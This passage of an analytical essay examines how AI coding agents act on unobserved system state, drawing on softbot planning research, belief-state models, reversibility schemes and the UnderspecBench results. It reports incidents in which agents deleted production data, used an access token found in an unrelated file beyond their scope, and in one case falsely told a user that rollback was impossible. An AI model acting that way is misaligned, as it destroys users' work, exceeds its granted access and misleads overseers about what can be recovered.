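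The agent could have checked Grigorev's destroy command by running `terraform plan -destroy` and reading the list, which would have taken about a minute. The course site was down for a day, or 86,400 seconds. Even if each second of the outage wasted only one second of one person's time, the check was worth making at any p above 60/86,400, or about 1 in 1,440. The agent had good reasons to think the command was safe, but not good enough to make it 99.9% sure.

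### What should change as the stakes rise

The rule predicts that, if p and c stay the same, a rational user of defaults will start checking once L passes c/p. With the numbers above, that happens at 500 seconds of lost work, or a little over eight minutes. Across many tasks with different values of p, the share of actions that the agent checks should rise with L. If the possible loss is ten times as large, a tenth of the doubt should be enough to prompt a check.

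Higher stakes also justify slower checks. If an assumption has a 2% chance of being wrong and a mistake would waste eight hours of work, a perfect check is worth making if it takes up to 576 seconds. The agent should therefore ask a user who takes five minutes to answer if it has no quicker way to find out. An agent that checks at the same moderate rate whether it is creating a scratch file or deleting a shared database is not following the rule. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* that signs of wider potential damage barely reduced agents' tendency to act.

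A defender of defaults can accept such evidence and keep the rule, arguing that the agent's estimates are at fault and need better calibration. About 2% of the assumptions that a well-calibrated agent treats as 98% safe turn out to be wrong, and the agent would also need a realistic idea of how much harm those failures do. Doubting everything would bring back the interruptions. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* reports that GPT-6 Astra asks for clarification more often than earlier models, and that it can stop when the user expects it to make a reasonable assumption and continue.

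Better calibration requires more than a better default, though, as an example from McCarthy shows. Someone wants to catch a train at a station on the far side of the tracks. A train might be coming, so he takes the bridge instead of walking across the rails. But he should not conclude that a train is coming, because he would then think he was too late and give up. Either assumption would get one of his two decisions wrong, so he has to keep both possibilities in mind. An agent that weighs pL against c has to do the same. If it settles on "this is a test database" and drops the remaining 2%, it no longer has the probability it needs for that comparison.

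## The case for treating the unseen as unknown

An agent can also make the open-world assumption, treating whatever it has not observed as unknown. When an action depends on an unknown fact, the agent looks or asks first. One concern is that such an agent would spend all its time looking. Researchers at the University of Washington worked on this problem in the early 1990s, with programs that ran UNIX commands much as coding agents do today.

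### Which Mitchell?

*A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes a softbot, short for software robot, that could move files, send mail and query online directories. A person stated a goal by filling in a form, and a planner searched for a sequence of commands that would achieve it.

Their main example is the request "Send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU" (Carnegie Mellon University). Suppose the softbot's records contain one Mitchell at CMU. A program that made the closed-world assumption would conclude that there are no others and send him the memos. The softbot instead runs `finger mitchell@cmu.edu`, a command that looks up users by name. If it finds several Mitchells, it asks the person which one they meant. It also records that its list of Mitchells at CMU is complete, so it won't need to run the command again for the next request.

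Etzioni and Weld did not want the softbot to ask about every incomplete name. If the request had named Satyanarayanan, there might well be only one at CMU, and asking for his first name would be "gratuitous and annoying". But if the request gave no workplace for Mitchell, the softbot would have to search the whole internet. It therefore estimates beforehand how much work a search would take, and if it would take a lot, it asks for Mitchell's workplace, city or field. It weighs the effort of searching against the nuisance of asking, much as in the assume-or-check rule, but it does not have the option of assuming that the only Mitchell it has information about is the right one.

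### Local closed-world knowledge

The softbot's planner was called XII, for "execution and incomplete information". As Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, explain, XII keeps two databases. One contains individual facts, each marked true or false. The other contains statements about where the first database is complete, and these statements are the agent's local closed-world knowledge, or LCW. If Φ is a formula with variables in it, then

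LCW(Φ) means: for every substitution θ, if Φθ is true in the world, then Φθ is in the fact database

The formula parent.dir(f, /tex) means that file f is directly inside the directory `/tex`, and replacing the variable f with thesis.tex gives the claim that thesis.tex is there. If the agent has local closed-world information (LCW) for this formula and that claim is missing from its facts, then thesis.tex is not in the directory. Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas (2000) state the general condition in *Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption*. When an agent has LCW for a formula Φ, what it knows entails either Φθ or ¬Φθ for every substitution θ of names for variables, so no instance of Φ remains unknown.

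To answer a question, XII looks for the fact in its first database and returns the stored value if it finds one. If the fact is missing, XII checks whether an LCW statement covers it. If one does, XII answers "false". Otherwise, it answers "unknown".

Suppose `/tex` contains two files, paper.tex and proofs.tex, and a subdirectory called `old`. The softbot runs `ls -a`, which also shows names that begin with a dot. XII adds the three entries to its facts and adds LCW(parent.dir(f, /tex)) to its second database. It can then answer some questions about the directory but not others:

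| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is paper.tex in `/tex`? | True | The listing contained it |
| Is thesis.tex in `/tex`? | False | The listing was complete and did not contain it |
| Is thesis.tex in `/tex/old`? | Unknown | The agent has not listed `/tex/old` |
| Does paper.tex have over 5,000 words? | Unknown | `ls -a` does not count words |

Before running `rm -r /tex`, which deletes that directory and everything below it, an agent would therefore also need to list `/tex/old` and any directories inside it.

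Golden and colleagues stress that XII makes no closed-world assumption when it concludes that thesis.tex is not in `/tex`. It has run a command that returns every entry, so its information is complete. Open-world reasoning could not prove from a list of owners that a file on the shared disk had no owner unless the list was guaranteed to be complete. Some commands provide that guarantee.

Many commands return incomplete information. A web search, for example, returns only some of the matching pages. Even `ls -a` gives a language model incomplete information if the harness shortens a long listing before passing it on. An agent that doesn't notice the shortening would wrongly assume it has local closed-world knowledge of the directory.

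### How the agent loses what it knew

Commands that only observe can add local closed-world (LCW) knowledge but never remove it, while commands that change the system can do both. If the softbot deletes every file in `/tex`, it knows the directory's contents completely, even if it knew nothing about them before. If it knows the length of every file in a directory and compresses one of them, that file's length becomes unknown and XII withdraws its LCW statement about lengths. Moving a new file into the directory can have the same effect, because the softbot may not know its length, but measuring that one file is enough to keep the statement. Moving a file out leaves the statement valid, since the softbot still knows the lengths of all the remaining files.

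XII accounts for these losses while it plans. When one step supplies complete knowledge that a later step needs, XII checks whether any step scheduled between them could destroy that knowledge. If so, it can move that step before the observation or after the action that needs the knowledge.

In the DataTalks.Club incident, unpacking the archive was a step of this kind. A planner with an accurate description of unpacking would have marked the contents of any overwritten file as unknown. It would then have had to reread the state file before running a command that deletes whatever the file lists.

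Changes made by other people are harder to handle. Golden and colleagues assume that nothing changes without the planner's knowledge, or at least that the world changes more slowly than XII plans and acts. But on a shared computer, another user can save a file in `/tex` a second after the softbot lists the directory. The softbot therefore gave its facts and LCW statements expiry times, and it could recover from some errors caused by outdated information. An expiry time limits how long the agent assumes that something stays true. A shorter limit makes the agent look more often, but also makes it less likely to act on something that has changed.

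### How much looking it takes

Golden and colleagues tested whether the second database was worth maintaining. On a real UNIX system, they gave the softbot two sets of file-handling problems, such as finding a file of more than 5,000 words that contained the word "theorem". The softbot attempted each set with and without LCW. It began with both databases empty and kept what it learned from one problem to the next.

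| Problem set | Commands run without LCW | Commands run with LCW | Computing time without LCW | Computing time with LCW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 problems, 13 of them solvable | 724 | 55 | 966 s | 109 s |
| 14 problems, all solvable | 140 | 55 | 160 s | 94 s |

In a typical file search, the softbot without LCW ran 16 unnecessary `ls` commands and 6 unnecessary `pwd` commands, which report the current directory. With LCW it ran none. The savings were greatest in the set that included impossible problems. An agent looking for a file that doesn't exist needs a way to know when it has looked everywhere, and without LCW the softbot kept searching. It failed to finish eight problems in that set within the 100-second limit per problem, so it would have run more than 724 commands without the limit.

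In *Sound and Efficient Closed-World Reasoning for Planning* (1997), Etzioni, Golden and Weld report that XII took about 2 milliseconds on average to work out whether a missing fact was false, and about 1.2 milliseconds to update its records. The method is sound but incomplete, so it sometimes returns "unknown" when "false" would follow from what the agent knows. It still made more than 99% of the desired inferences, and a missed inference could lead to an unnecessary observation but not to a false belief. The method reduced the number of commands the softbot executed by a factor of one hundred.

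The 1994 softbot experiment addresses the worry about endless looking by showing that an agent can treat missing facts as unknown and still avoid looking twice at the same thing. It is weaker evidence against relying on defaults. Both versions of the softbot treated missing facts as unknown, and Golden and colleagues did not compare them with an agent that assumed the usual case. They also measured commands and time, not damage, so the experiment doesn't show how many harmful mistakes the first look prevents.

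### Degrees of belief

XII's "unknown" covers both a file that almost certainly exists and one that almost certainly doesn't. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) object to this kind of record in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. In their example, an agent is fairly sure it knows the combination of a lock. The agent might sensibly try the combination before looking for better information, but a planner that can only mark facts as known or unknown cannot represent that degree of confidence.

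Their alternative uses the partially observable Markov decision process, the model used earlier for the agent loop. In their notation, it has a set S of states, a set A of actions, a set Ω of observations, a reward R(s, a) and two probabilities. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a takes the environment from state s to state s′, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o after action a has led to s′.

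Instead of choosing actions directly from its whole history, the agent keeps a belief state b, which assigns a probability b(s) to each state. After taking action a and observing o, it calculates a new belief state b′:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability of s′ before the agent accounts for the observation. The O term then weights that probability by how likely the observation is in s′. Pr(o | a, b) is the overall probability of the observation, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If the model is correct, the resulting belief state contains all the information in the agent's history about the current state.

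Suppose an agent is working on a database that is either a test copy or the production one. From the address, it gives "test" a probability of 0.9 and "production" 0.1. It then reads a few rows of the customer table and finds names and email addresses that look real. This sign is ambiguous, because developers sometimes fill test databases with realistic data. Let us say that an agent would see such rows in 90% of production databases and 30% of test databases. Reading the table does not turn one kind of database into the other, so the sum in the formula is just the old probability:

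production: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09
test: 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27
Pr(o | a, b) = 0.09 + 0.27 = 0.36

b′(production) = 0.09 / 0.36 = 0.25
b′(test) = 0.27 / 0.36 = 0.75

"Test" is still the more likely state, so an agent that recorded only the most likely state would leave its record unchanged, although the probability of production has risen from 10% to 25%. The increase can change what the agent should do. Suppose dropping the tables would destroy eight hours of work if the database is production, and the only way to find out is to wait an hour for a colleague to reply. At 10%, the expected loss from going ahead is 48 minutes, so the wait isn't worthwhile. At 25%, the expected loss is two hours, so the agent should wait.

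The T term can represent changes made by other people. Suppose there is a 1% chance each hour that a colleague will point the address at the production server, and nobody ever points it back. An agent that was certain in the morning that the address pointed at the test server should, eight hours later, believe there is about an 8% chance that it points at production. The agent's belief weakens gradually, whereas a fact with an expiry time is treated as fully known until it expires.

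In this model, looking is an action, and the agent looks when the value of the information exceeds the penalty for looking. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a tiger behind one of two doors and a reward behind the other. The agent can open a door or listen, and listening indicates the correct side 85% of the time. If it starts with no idea where the tiger is, its best policy is to listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, which makes it 97% sure by the formula above. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the agent needs a difference of five, which makes it about 96% sure. When observations are less reliable, the agent gathers more of them but acts at about the same level of confidence.

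### Too many states

The tiger problem has two states, three actions and two possible observations. A plan must specify what to do after each possible observation, so there are 27 two-step plans and more than 600 trillion five-step plans. Only five of the two-step plans are ever the best choice. Kaelbling and colleagues present an algorithm that avoids generating most of the plans that are never best. But the algorithm needs a list of every state, and a system described by just 30 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion states.

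Later researchers used approximate plans. The method in *Point-based approximations for fast POMDP solving* calculates good actions for a selected set of belief states instead of all of them. An agent can also restrict the calculation to the question it needs to answer. The database example needed two states and a few multiplications, although the computer it describes could be in an enormous number of states.

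### Where the model comes from

Kaelbling and colleagues assume that the agent has "a complete and correct model" of how the world behaves. The softbot's programmers had to write such a model by hand, describing the conditions each command required and the effects it had. XII reduced this work by deriving many of the LCW effects automatically, but it could not check whether the programmers' descriptions were correct.

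One of Golden and colleagues' own examples shows how easy it is to make an error. They write that XII can make every file in a directory readable by a group of users by running `chmod g+r *`, without knowing which files are there. But in ordinary UNIX shells, the asterisk skips names that begin with a dot. A planner that accepted this description would record that it had changed every file, even though it had missed the hidden ones.

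Probabilities are just as hard to obtain, and the 30% and 90% in the database example were invented. But as with the assume-or-check rule, a rough estimate is often good enough. If realistic rows appeared in 60% of test databases instead of 30%, the probability that the database is in production would fall from 25% to 14%, which would still justify a ten-second check before dropping the tables. Language models are now another source for the missing descriptions, since they were trained on a great deal of text about what commands do, and in some recent agents the model itself keeps a written record of its beliefs.

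### Facts nobody listed

The hardest objection is that nobody can list in advance everything that might be true of an open environment. In the probabilistic model, a state missing from S has no probability, and no observation can give it one. Suppose the database is a test copy in which a colleague keeps the only results of an experiment. An agent that considers only "test, safe to delete" and "production" may gather enough evidence against production that it confidently deletes the results.

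One LCW statement covers any filename, so XII does not need a list of every object. But the agent can't keep only part of a statement. Suppose it knows all the PostScript files in `/tex`, and then moves in a file called fig whose format it doesn't know. Its knowledge of the PostScript files there is no longer complete, so it must either examine fig or drop the LCW statement. If it drops the statement, it also loses the knowledge that countless other files are not PostScript files in `/tex`.

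PSIPLAN, a planning language that Babaian and Schmolze (2000), in *PSIPLAN*, introduced, keeps the general statement and adds an exception:

[¬PostScript(x) ∨ ¬In(x, /tex) except x = a.ps, x = fig]

The statement means that nothing is a PostScript file in `/tex` except possibly a.ps and fig. If the agent also knows that a.ps is a PostScript file in the directory, it only has to check fig when somebody asks for all of them. *Efficient Open World Reasoning for Planning* (Babaian and Schmolze, 2006) gives a similar example about a warehouse. A robot has to identify every container of fragile goods bound for Boston. It knows that container B holds fragile goods, that C might, and that no others do. If it also knows that C is going to Chicago, it only needs to find out where B is going.

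Babaian and Schmolze proved that this reasoning is sound and complete even when the set of objects is unknown or infinite. Under reasonable limits on the form of the statements, the time it takes grows only polynomially with their number. Babaian also worked with Grosz and Shieber on Writer's Aid, a program that used PSIPLAN to search an author's preferred sources for papers and bibliographic records. Doherty and colleagues found another efficient and complete method. It allows more varied statements about where knowledge is complete, but they had not yet worked out how to update those statements after an action.

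Other researchers studied how an agent can choose what to observe. Off and Zhang's *Open-Ended Domain Model for Continual Forward Search HTN Planning* (2011) proposes a planner that identifies the unknown facts relevant to its task and uses them as a starting point for gathering information. De Giacomo and Levesque's *Two Approaches to Efficient Open-World Reasoning* shows that an agent that senses the right facts at the right time can use a simple procedure that is otherwise correct only for closed worlds. Neither approach requires the agent to resolve every unknown before it acts.

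These systems allow for objects they have no record of, but not for new kinds of fact. PSIPLAN can reason about an unknown file, but only using the properties and relations its programmers defined. If they did not include "another team depends on this", the planner cannot mark that fact as unknown or try to check it. Language models may do better because they can mention a possibility that no programmer listed, though they may not do so just before running a command.

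PSIPLAN also assumes that the agent's existing beliefs are correct and that its actions have predictable effects. Its efficient version leaves out actions whose effects depend on conditions, such as a command that deletes a server only if a state file lists it. Babaian and Schmolze say such actions would be easy to add to the language but would make complete planning harder.

Sometimes an agent also can't learn a fact until it has acted, when it is too late to choose differently. Golden and colleagues cite Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", in which a man must open one of two doors and can find out what is behind a door only by opening it. Even an agent that knows about every file on a disk can still make an unsafe plan. Etzioni and Weld imagine asking a softbot to bring disk use below 90%, which it could do by deleting irreplaceable documents that have no backup. They suggested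 that a softbot should refuse to make destructive changes at all, but in 1994 they had not yet built that safeguard.

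## The case for limiting what a wrong assumption can damage

Looking and asking reduce an agent's mistakes about what it has not seen, but no agent avoids them all. A third view is therefore that an agent's actions should be limited in what they can affect and should be reversible, whatever the agent believes about the system, so that its mistakes do less damage.

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, worked out a version of this for softbots. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's stories, in which robots must not harm people even when ordered to. Weld and Etzioni were mostly concerned with lost files, like the irreplaceable documents in their disk-space example.

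### Two constraints

Weld and Etzioni considered giving the agent a numerical score for every outcome, but in the worst case it would then have to compare every possible plan to find the best one. They chose simpler constraints. The first kind, dont-disturb, names a condition that the agent must never make false:

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

One constraint on a softbot requires every file either to still exist or to have a copy on tape. The softbot may delete a file that has a copy, but deleting a file without one would violate the constraint. *Building Softbots for UNIX* (Etzioni, Lesh and Segal) describes a blunter constraint that forbids deleting any file, which would also stop a softbot from clearing out files that are safely on tape.

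Let W₀ be the description of the world before the agent starts and Wⱼ the description after its jth action. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j and every substitution θ of names for variables,

if W₀ entails Cθ, then Wⱼ entails Cθ

The agent only has to avoid new violations. If a constraint protects the privacy of a user's files and everyone can already read one of them, the agent can leave that file as it is. Constraints therefore never conflict with one another, since an agent that does nothing satisfies them all.

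Before the planner adds an action to a plan, it works out when the action would break a constraint. Running `rm paper.tex` would break one if paper.tex is not on tape. The planner has four possible responses to such a threat. It can ignore the threat if the action's effect is already true, but paper.tex has not been deleted yet. If the effect occurs only under some condition, it can make sure the condition is false, but `rm` deletes the file regardless. (This response would suit `terraform destroy`, whose effects depend on the state file.) The remaining options are to copy paper.tex to tape first, or to leave the deletion out of the plan and look for another way to free space. If there is no other way, the softbot declines the request, because a dont-disturb constraint takes priority over the user's orders.

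The second kind of constraint, restore, allows temporary changes. A softbot under restore(compressed(f)) can uncompress old mail files to search them, but it must recompress them before it finishes. User requests outrank this constraint, so the softbot will leave a file uncompressed if that is the only way to do what the user wants.

The planner deals with restore constraints only after it has found a plan that achieves the goal, so it can choose a method that leaves a permanent mess when another would have left none. Weld and Etzioni did not encounter this problem in the cases they studied, partly, they say, because "most actions are reversible" in software and in kitchens. Where some actions can't be reversed, an agent needs to consider cleanup when it chooses the method.

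### When the agent does not know whether a constraint applies

Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent had complete information and that nothing else changed the system. They called weakening these assumptions the most important open question.

When an agent's description of the world is incomplete, the definition of dont-disturb protects only the files the agent knows about, so this safety rule contains a closed-world assumption. Suppose `/tex/old` holds the only copy of thesis.tex, and a softbot that has never listed that directory runs `rm -r /tex`. Its description W₀ does not entail that thesis.tex exists or that it is on tape. The "if" part of the definition therefore fails, and the deletion counts as satisfying the constraint.

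The planner's test is stricter. When the agent doesn't know whether paper.tex is on tape, the test still returns the condition "if paper.tex is not on tape", and the planner must rule that out before it adds the deletion. An unknown therefore blocks the deletion just as a missing copy does. Golden's *Leap Before You Look* describes XII's successor, PUCCINI, which counts a goal as achieved only when the agent knows it is true. The agent can gain that knowledge by observing the fact or by making it true, so here PUCCINI could rule out the condition by checking what is on the tape or by making a copy.

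To restore a setting, an agent also has to know its original value, and changing the setting overwrites that value. PUCCINI therefore treats the original value as something it can learn only before the change. For example, an agent that makes a file readable by everyone without first recording the old permissions can't later tell from the file what to restore.

Neither planner had to resolve every unknown. An agent can risk a wrong guess if the failure would be visible and do little harm. Etzioni and colleagues thought it reasonable for a softbot to assume that it has permission to use a file, because if the assumption is wrong, the softbot gets an error message and makes another plan. PUCCINI could also act on an assumption and verify it afterwards. Golden's example is someone who opens a safe by trying every combination, which works unless the safe has an alarm.

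### What makes an action reversible

*Revisable by Design* (2026) gives an algebraic definition. An action a is reversible if some other action a⁻¹ exactly cancels it:

exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) ≡ id

Here exec(a) is the change that a makes to the world, ∘ means that the right-hand change happens first, and id is no change. By this definition, deleting a folder is irreversible. Deleting an empty folder called `old` leaves the same result as deleting one with a thesis in it, so no single later command could restore both.

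If the agent first copies the folder, the two cases no longer end in the same state, because the copies differ. The agent doesn't have to look inside, and the copy will contain the thesis even if the agent was certain the folder was empty. The main advantage of the third view over the other two is that a copy protects files nobody suspected were there. Copying the test database would also save the experimental results that a colleague had left in it.

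Some harnesses make such copies automatically. In *L3M* (2026), the harness saves a file's old contents before any file tool writes to it, and groups the saved versions by turn so it can undo a whole turn at once. It also ranks each tool by the least reversible thing it can do.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for exact restoration. There must be a full record of the earlier state. The agent must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. And nobody outside can have seen the changed state or acted on it. They sort actions into five classes:

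| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Listing changes to a project | Act |
| Restorable | Writing back the recorded state | Saving a version of a project | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | A further action at a known, limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or use an approved budget |
| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Removing files from the set to be saved next | Ask every time |
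| Irreversible | Nothing works | Changing rows in a database | Never act alone |

An action that their program does not recognize goes in the last class, so here too "unknown" is treated as the dangerous case.

The examples are default labels, and the right label for a particular action often depends on facts the agent may not have. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three restored unsaved text in a rich-text editor. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the program's labels, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed, he agreed with 75 and rated 67 actions as less reversible than their labels indicated. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who could undo the change and whether outsiders had seen it.

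### Previews, locks, backups and separate accounts

After the DataTalks.Club incident, Grigorev added several protections to his system, and they illustrate what the third view means in practice.

He now generates a Terraform plan, reads it and runs the commands himself. Such a plan is only as complete as Terraform's record of what exists. A preview of `terraform destroy` would have listed the course platform only after the agent unpacked the archive. The original plan to create about a hundred resources accurately previewed what Terraform would do, but it could not show that many of them already existed.

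Grigorev also turned on deletion protection in Terraform's configuration and in AWS. While it is on, a command to delete the database fails even if the agent is sure the database is a duplicate. Grigorev notes that a person can still turn the protection off from the command line. An agent with the same access could do so too, and if it is sure the database is a duplicate, it might see the protection as an obstacle to the cleanup.

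His new backups sit outside Terraform's control, so a destroy command that follows the state file won't delete them. Before the incident he had never fully tested a restore, and until someone restores a backup, nobody has observed whether it works. Every night, an automated job now creates a new database from the latest backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and counts the rows in one table to check that it works. This is much better evidence than a message that the backup succeeded, though it doesn't show that every table is complete. The job also runs while the original database still exists, so it can't show whether the backup would survive the original's deletion, which is the risk the separate copies are meant to address.

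For his new website, Grigorev was considering separate AWS accounts for development and production. An agent may have read nothing that distinguishes a test system from production, and better reasoning can't fix that. Separate accounts help because a command run with test-account credentials fails in production. This works only if the agent can't find production credentials elsewhere, such as in a configuration file it is allowed to read.

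### What these protections miss

Restoring a backup can't undo a disclosure. If an agent emails a customer list to the wrong person, deleting the message from the sender's account doesn't erase what the recipient has seen. The description of *L3M* acknowledges that its undo "cannot recall what the world already saw". Resetting the agent doesn't help either. *Revisable by Design* points out that a harness can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point, but the outside world may not revert with it. An agent reset to the moment before it made a payment has no record of the payment and may make it again.

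Other effects spread beyond the object the agent named. Saving an edited configuration file may trigger an automatic deployment, and putting the old file back does not reverse what the deployment did. Waghmare and Sufi therefore say that having a saved copy of one private file does not justify treating payments, access changes or triggered automation as restorable.

Undoing an agent's action can also rest on a wrong assumption. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file and someone else edit it afterward, then restored a copy made before the agent's edit. This erased the other person's work in all eight trials. When they merged the versions instead, the later work survived if the two edits were in different paragraphs. If the edits were on the same line, the program left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

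A similar problem occurred with Git, which stores successive versions of a project. The usual command for undoing the latest saved version undoes the agent's work only if the agent saved that version. When a colleague had saved another version after the agent's, the command removed the colleague's version from the project's current history and left the agent's in place. In a database test, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added, and the database then looked as it had at the start. All three procedures relied on the persistence assumption that nothing had changed since the agent acted. These small tests on made-up files show that such losses can happen but don't measure how often.

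Sorting actions by reversibility may not spare users many interruptions. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recordings of 1,209 harmless agent runs. The rules would have triggered 1,904 approval requests, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes. Saving copies of private files first would have removed only one of the 1,904 requests.

Few research systems offer any kind of undo. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents' memory and stored state, found a rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works. That count includes systems that can only correct their own stored facts; reversing effects on the outside world was rarer still.

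### Why partial protection still helps

A defender of the third view can accept all these limits, because protection doesn't have to be perfect to reduce L, the loss from a wrong assumption in the assume-or-check rule. Suppose a restore takes t seconds and works with probability r. The loss becomes

L′ = rt + (1 − r)L

Take the directory that may hold eight hours of work, with a 2% chance that the agent is wrong to delete it, and suppose a restore takes five minutes:

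| Backup | Loss if wrong | Expected loss | A 10-second check pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28,800 s | 576 s | 0.035% |
| Works 90% of the time | 3,150 s | 63 s | 0.32% |
| Works 99% of the time | 585 s | 11.7 s | 1.7% |

Even the less reliable backup removes almost nine-tenths of the expected loss. With the more reliable one, a ten-second look is barely worth the time. A developer who dislikes interruptions therefore has a reason to set up backups, since an agent can safely ask fewer questions when its mistakes do little damage.

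In this calculation, r is the probability that the restore works *after the mistake has happened*, not the share of nights on which the backup job succeeds. If the command that deletes the data also deletes the backup, r is zero, however reliable the job was.

An agent that overestimates r can end up worse off than one that knows it has no backup. Suppose it believes a backup would work 99% of the time and sees a 1% chance that someone needs the directory. According to the table, it should delete without looking. If the backup doesn't exist, the agent has accepted an expected loss of 288 seconds to avoid a ten-second check.

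A backup doesn't reduce the loss L from a message sent to the wrong person, so the agent can only reduce p, the probability that its assumption is wrong. The softbot did this by looking up every Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon before it sent the budget memos.

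## How often agents act on guessed state

How much checking and protection an agent needs depends partly on how often it acts on guesses and how often those guesses are wrong. Incident reports show that wrong guesses have destroyed files and databases, but not how common such guesses are. Three benchmarks published in 2026 give rates, but only for tasks their designers chose.

### Three wrong guesses

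In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, to reorganize a folder. According to WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025), the agent ran `mkdir` to create a new folder, but the command failed. The agent then tried to move Gupta's files into it anyway. When the destination folder doesn't exist, the Windows `move` command renames the file to the folder's name instead. Every file was therefore given the same name and overwrote the one before it, until only the last was left. The agent had assumed that the folder existed because it had run a command to create it, though listing the parent directory would have shown that it didn't.

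This explanation comes from Gupta's own analysis. The agent was less definite, and Slashdot quotes it as writing that the command had "likely failed silently". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* says the deletion "reportedly" happened, and ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* says Gupta's original GitHub post has since been deleted.

PocketOS, whose software car rental companies use to run their businesses, lost its production database on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, an environment where developers test changes before release. It hit a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. It found an access token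 in an unrelated file and sent one request to delete the volume, which held the production data and its backups.

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" and had not checked whether production used the same volume. The agent wrote this explanation afterward, so it is weak evidence of why the agent ran the command. But Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, confirms that an agent used a token from the customer's machine to delete a production volume.

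Crane had made a wrong assumption too. He had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete volumes.

Ji and colleagues cite the incident as a case where the instruction did not enforce the scope the user intended. Crane emphasizes that Cursor's standing rules told the agent not to run destructive commands without a request, although the rule the agent quoted was about Git. Crane initially had only a three-month-old backup to restore, but Abdelwahab reports that Railway later recovered all the data. Deletions through Railway's programming interface used to take effect immediately, while those made on its website could be undone for 48 hours. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both, according to Tom's Hardware.

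In a third case, an agent's guess was too pessimistic. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr. It then told him that Replit's rollback feature could not restore databases and that every earlier version was gone. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked, ITPro reports.

Incident reports like these can't establish a failure rate, because they don't include how many comparable commands agents ran. Ten such losses would be a rate of one in a hundred if agents had run 1,000 commands, but one in a million if they had run ten million. People also rarely write about a guess that was right, or about a wrong one that wasted only five minutes. Because each incident happened only once, a report can't show what the agent would have done if the instruction had been clearer or the stakes higher.

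### How UnderspecBench works

Ji and colleagues designed a benchmark, UnderspecBench, that varies only the instruction given to the agent. It has 69 families of tasks from DevOps, the work of releasing and running software. The tasks include deleting old branches of a project, rolling back a release and silencing an alert. Each family is based on a documented incident, a published vulnerability or the known behavior of a tool.

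Every family has 32 versions of its instruction, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The versions vary in how clearly the user states the intended action (four levels), how precisely the user identifies the target (four levels) and how much damage a mistake could do (two levels). At the clearest target level, the instruction names one object in full. Vaguer versions use phrases such as "the old one", which fit several objects. The same operation runs on a contained system at the lower damage level and on a shared or production system at the higher one, where a mistake would affect other people and be irreversible.

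Every version within a family has the same files, tools and correct action. Each run takes place in an isolated container with confirmation prompts turned off. Some tools, such as Git, are real, while heavier services are simulated and return realistic output and errors.

After each run, a program compares the environment with its earlier state and sets three yes-or-no values. I is true if the agent performed the intended action on the intended target, W if it acted on a wrong object, and O if it did something broader or more destructive than the task required. With ∧ for "and", two outcomes follow:

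safe success = I ∧ ¬W ∧ ¬O
overstep = W ∨ O

Every run in which the agent acts is either a safe success or an overstep. If the agent deletes the right branch with a command that also removes others, the run is an overstep. In runs where the agent does not act, it asks a question, refuses, stops after an analysis or a dry run, or ends without a useful reply.

Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of harness and model:

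| Harness and model | Acted | Safe success | Overstepped | Overstepped, of runs that acted | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
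| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |

The paper's abstract reports boundary violations in 55.8–67.8% of runs, but that range counts only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the range is 27.0–46.3%.

DeepSeek-v4 had both the most safe successes and the most oversteps because it nearly always acted. A ranking by completed tasks alone would put it first. When it acted, it was right 44% of the time, the same as Haiku in Claude Code, which stopped to ask in almost half its runs. Haiku was therefore no more accurate than DeepSeek when it acted, even though it asked more often, but the two models may also differ in skill.

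### Vague targets and higher stakes

The next table compares the two ends of each axis, with all five configurations pooled. DeepSeek-v4 has more weight in these figures than the others. The last three columns include only runs in which the agent acted.

| Instruction | Acted | Safe success | Wrong target | Too broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target named in full | 70.9% | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Target at its vaguest | 59.5% | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |
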